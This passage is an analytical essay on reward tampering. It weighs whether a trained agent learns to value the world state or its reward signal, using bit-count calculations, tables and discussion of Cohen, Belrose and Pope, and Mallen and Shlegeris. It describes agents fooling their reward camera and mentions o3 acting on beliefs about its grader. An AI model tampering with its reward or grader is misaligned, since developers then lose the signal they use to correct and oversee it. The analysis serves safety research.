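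Another example from Belrose and Pope shows how an explicit objective can fail to predict behaviour. A hospital's planning system asks a language model for many possible treatment plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the one with the lowest risk. Given enough plans, it would probably pick one that exploits a flaw in the scoring, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating. They see no reason to expect it to blackmail anyone into cancelling surgery. Similarly, an agent that searches for high predicted reward might choose an action that its own reward predictor wrongly scores as excellent, and that action might not raise either the number on the box or the number the camera records.

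A newer approach starts from behaviour instead of program length. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris propose that AIs will tend to have the internal patterns that lead to behaviour that causes training to select those patterns. They note that people who expect AIs to want reward, to have a mixture of habits or to have almost arbitrary long-term goals all rely on the fact that such AIs would behave in ways reinforcement learning favours.

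This principle distinguishes the two reward hypotheses only once the agent starts tampering. If holding up the paper raises the reward, training strengthens whatever pattern made the agent do it, even if that pattern takes thousands more bits to describe. A prior over programs might predict the agent's initial goal, but selection can quickly change that goal.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* offers another way to predict a learned goal. It is a theory of why modern training tends to produce human-like AIs, starting with pretraining, in which a network must learn to write realistic dialogue between people. If fine-tuning mainly strengthens a character the network can already produce, we can ask what kind of character would tape up the camera. The length of each reward hypothesis would matter less than how such characters behave in the training text.

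### Testing the assumption about a large bias

Cohen and colleagues don't need the signal hypothesis to be simpler, only that the agent has no large bias against it. The earlier calculation shows how large a bias is too large. An experiment that costs about one step's gain is worth running if the agent cares about more than 1/p steps, where p is the probability it gives to the signal hypothesis. Each bit of bias roughly halves p, so the bias must be smaller than log₂ of the number of steps:

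| Steps the agent cares about | Largest bias that still allows the test |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 bits |
| 1,000 | 10 bits |
| 31.5 million (one a second for a year) | 25 bits |
| 1 quadrillion (one a second for about 32 million years) | 50 bits |

If an experiment gives up a thousandth as much reward, it can be worth running to test a hypothesis about 10 bits more complex. Short horizons make the test much less attractive, which helps explain why Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia (designing agents to care only about the near future) as a possible remedy.

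So the assumption is weaker than a claim about which hypothesis is simpler, but how much weaker depends on the likely size of the gap. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be anywhere from 1,000 bits in favour of one hypothesis to 1,000 bits in favour of the other. The signal hypothesis then has a 50% chance of being simpler, and an agent that plans a year ahead has about a 51% chance of passing the 25-bit test. The chance of passing rises to 75% if the gap is at most 50 bits either way, and to 100% if it is at most 20 bits.

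As Cohen's chess example suggested, the assumption is most plausible for agents that already represent both the state of the world and the signal, since only a few bits may then separate the hypotheses. Comparing program lengths can't give a more precise answer, because changing the universal computer can shift the difference between their lengths by more than 25 bits.

### A planner with two hypotheses and a network with one

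The calculation also assumes that the agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised agent that does. Such an agent can compare what it would gain under each hypothesis and judge the value of an experiment.

A trained network may have nothing that corresponds to those probabilities. If it has learned the world-state hypothesis, it predicts a reward of 0.45 when somebody holds up the paper while the box displays 0.45. It doesn't represent any hypothesis on which the reward would be 1, so it predicts no gain from the experiment, however far ahead it plans. The finished network behaves as if it were certain of the world-state hypothesis, even if the training procedure favoured that hypothesis only slightly.

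A network that has learned a mixture also differs from an undecided planner. A planner that gives each hypothesis a probability of one half predicts an average reward of 0.725 for the paper, and so does a network that averages the number on the box and the number the camera sees. After receiving a reward of 1, the planner becomes almost certain of the signal hypothesis and predicts 1 next time. The network predicts 0.725 again if the developers have frozen its weights.

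Training several copies doesn't necessarily solve this. If each copy independently has a 5% chance of learning the signal hypothesis, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten copies will learn it. A planner that assigned the hypothesis a 5% probability would always take it into account.

Planners and networks differ less when the network reasons in writing or learns in context. Such a model could write down both hypotheses, use the paper to test them and change its mind without changing its weights. Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 show that a model can at least act on beliefs about its grader. For agents like this, Cohen and colleagues' argument depends less on which hypothesis training favoured and more on which hypotheses the agent thinks of.

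### How reward errors can outweigh a prior

Data that separate the hypotheses can overcome a large prior advantage. Suppose the world-state hypothesis has a 20-bit lead but allows a camera error on one day in a thousand, while the signal hypothesis predicts every reading. If the camera makes two errors in 1,000 days, the world-state hypothesis pays for each error and also pays a little for each correct day, because it wasn't certain the camera would work:

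2 × log₂(1,000) + 998 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 19.9 + 1.4 = 21.4 bits

That is slightly more than its lead. One error more or less changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand:

| Camera errors in 1,000 days | Cost to the world-state hypothesis | Odds after a 20-bit lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 bits | World-state favoured by about 386,000 to 1 |
| 1 | 11.4 bits | World-state favoured by about 386 to 1 |
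| 2 | 21.4 bits | Signal favoured by about 2.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 31.3 bits | Signal favoured by about 2,600 to 1 |

Even if the camera fails exactly as often as the world-state hypothesis allows, there is about a 26% chance of two or more errors in 1,000 days. Over a longer period, the hypothesis loses an average of about 0.0114 bits a day, which uses up its 20-bit lead in roughly 1,750 days. If it must also predict which wrong number appears, and 100 wrong numbers are equally likely, each error adds another 6.6 bits to the loss.

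The signal hypothesis gains this advantage only if the agent can tell what the camera records. If the agent sees the same picture, it can read the same wrong digits and predict the reward that results from them. If the agent can't predict the errors, the signal hypothesis has to allow for them too, and they needn't favour either hypothesis.

A defender of the world-state hypothesis can add a model of the camera's faults. Suppose the software reads an 8 as a 3 whenever low sunlight hits the lens, and this explains both errors. If this rule takes 15 bits to describe, the world-state hypothesis stays about 5 bits ahead, however many more errors of this kind occur. If the rule takes 30 bits, leaving two errors unexplained takes fewer bits than adding the rule, but with a third error the rule takes fewer.

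Real networks may respond to such errors differently. A network could keep the world-state hypothesis and memorise two bad days, as Shah and colleagues' networks memorised exceptions to a simple cue. By contrast, a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that the agents in the coin game stopped ignoring the coin once researchers moved it in a couple of percent of training episodes. Rare examples can change what a network learns, but the number of bits they carry doesn't reliably predict when they will.

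A rule about sunlight also wouldn't predict the reward when the paper is between the box and the lens. The model of the camera's faults would have to cover anything that could come between them. It would then predict the same rewards as the signal hypothesis in every situation. The two could still differ in what the agent wants, because an agent could know that the paper would raise its reward and still care about the box.
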